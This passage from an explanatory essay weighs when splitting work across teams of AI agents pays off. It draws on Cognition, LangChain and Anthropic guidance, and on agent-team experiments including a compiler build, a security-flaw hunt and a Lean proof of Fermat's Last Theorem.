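Developers disagree about how much work to divide. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 for keeping everything in one thread, because agents can't fail to coordinate if the context is never split (summarized in *Cognition / Devin*). If two subagents build two parts of a program, each makes many small decisions that the other can't see, and the parts may not fit. Very long tasks eventually overflow a single context, so Cognition trained a smaller model to condense the history into its main events and decisions.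 This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a poor summary can also lose details.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared Cognition's case with Anthropic's and found that they agreed on more than it seemed. Both put most of the effort into making sure each agent has the information it needs. But their tasks differed. Subagents that search for facts mostly read, and two reports about different companies rarely conflict, while subagents that write code for the same program can easily make incompatible changes.

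An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports Cognition's worry about split information. Groups of four agents took a hidden profile test with two options, similar to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models were right 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Mythos 5, the strongest model, was therefore much better at sharing evidence than the others, but dividing the facts still made it less accurate.

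Supporters of teams point to projects too big for one agent to finish in a reasonable time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how developers at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on a single project for weeks, producing more than a million lines of code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, the compiler could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. These projects show that teams can produce large working programs, but neither account compares the team with a single agent given the same budget, so they don't show that using a team was better.

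Anthropic has become more cautious about teams of agents. In a January 2026 guide, it told developers that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent (reported in Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*). The guide also describes developers who spent months building elaborate teams, then found that better prompting of one agent worked just as well (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*).

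In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) went further and advised many companies to merge their subagents back into one main loop. The agent keeps a short prompt and loads "skills", sets of instructions for particular jobs, only when needed. In several companies' systems, this often gave better results than either a team of agents or one very long prompt, and it often cost less and ran faster. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that one customer's system became about twice as fast.

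Many of the agent teams that Anthropic criticizes were modeled on a company's organization chart, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns. Dividing work by department doesn't make the parts of a task independent, because a customer's question can involve all three, and each handoff between subagents can lose details. Each department also tested only its own subagent, so nobody measured whether the customer got a good answer. Anthropic doesn't name the companies, and the comparisons are less controlled than those of Kim and colleagues, but they support the same conclusion.

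The October guidance still recommends subagents when a long context measurably lowers the main agent's performance, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts, and when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

### When division pays

**The parts are independent.** Anthropic tested this with two kinds of project. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and shared what they learned on a forum. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still find theirs. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while separate agents that didn't communicate found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its 266 were in code the separate agents hadn't been told to search. Within the shared area, both methods used about the same number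 of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search, not from communication.

In the second project, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, in which every part affects the others. All the games were poor. Older models proposed hundreds of changes that conflicted and never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but only because each agent mostly worked on its own files. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent chief executive made little difference.

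**The material is too long for one context.** Willison notes in *Subagents* that even when the material fits, tests often show better results below 200,000 tokens. A subagent can read a large amount of code in its own context and return an answer, but this only works if the answer stays short. The developer in *The Orchestrator's Tax* ran three tasks in parallel and cut the time from about 25 minutes to 12. But when the main agent checked on its subagents, a tool copied one of their full logs into its context, adding tens of thousands of tokens that the subagents were supposed to keep out.

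**The search can go in several directions at once.** The agents have to look in different places, which copies of one model don't necessarily do on their own. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the fantasy game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. This is another form of the correlation that limits voting, but here it wastes effort as well as repeating errors. A lead agent can avoid the duplication by giving each subagent a different area, as Anthropic's research system did with the companies.

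Dividing an interactive task among agents helps when something checks the parts against clear criteria before they are combined. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a checking agent told only to decide whether the work is good will approve almost anything.

The best example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in Lean in August 2026. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had written a complete proof that a computer could check. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build the software that organized the work as a tree of smaller statements. Agents could prove different statements in parallel, and Lean checked each proof. In 11 days, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

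This project met all four conditions. The statements could be proved separately, the whole proof was far too long for one context, and many agents could search for proofs at once. Lean also solved the problem of handoffs, because an agent that uses a theorem needs only its exact statement, not its proof. The parts of a web application have no such guarantee of fitting together, so even when Opus's lead agent wrote down how they should fit, someone still had to run the finished application to check.
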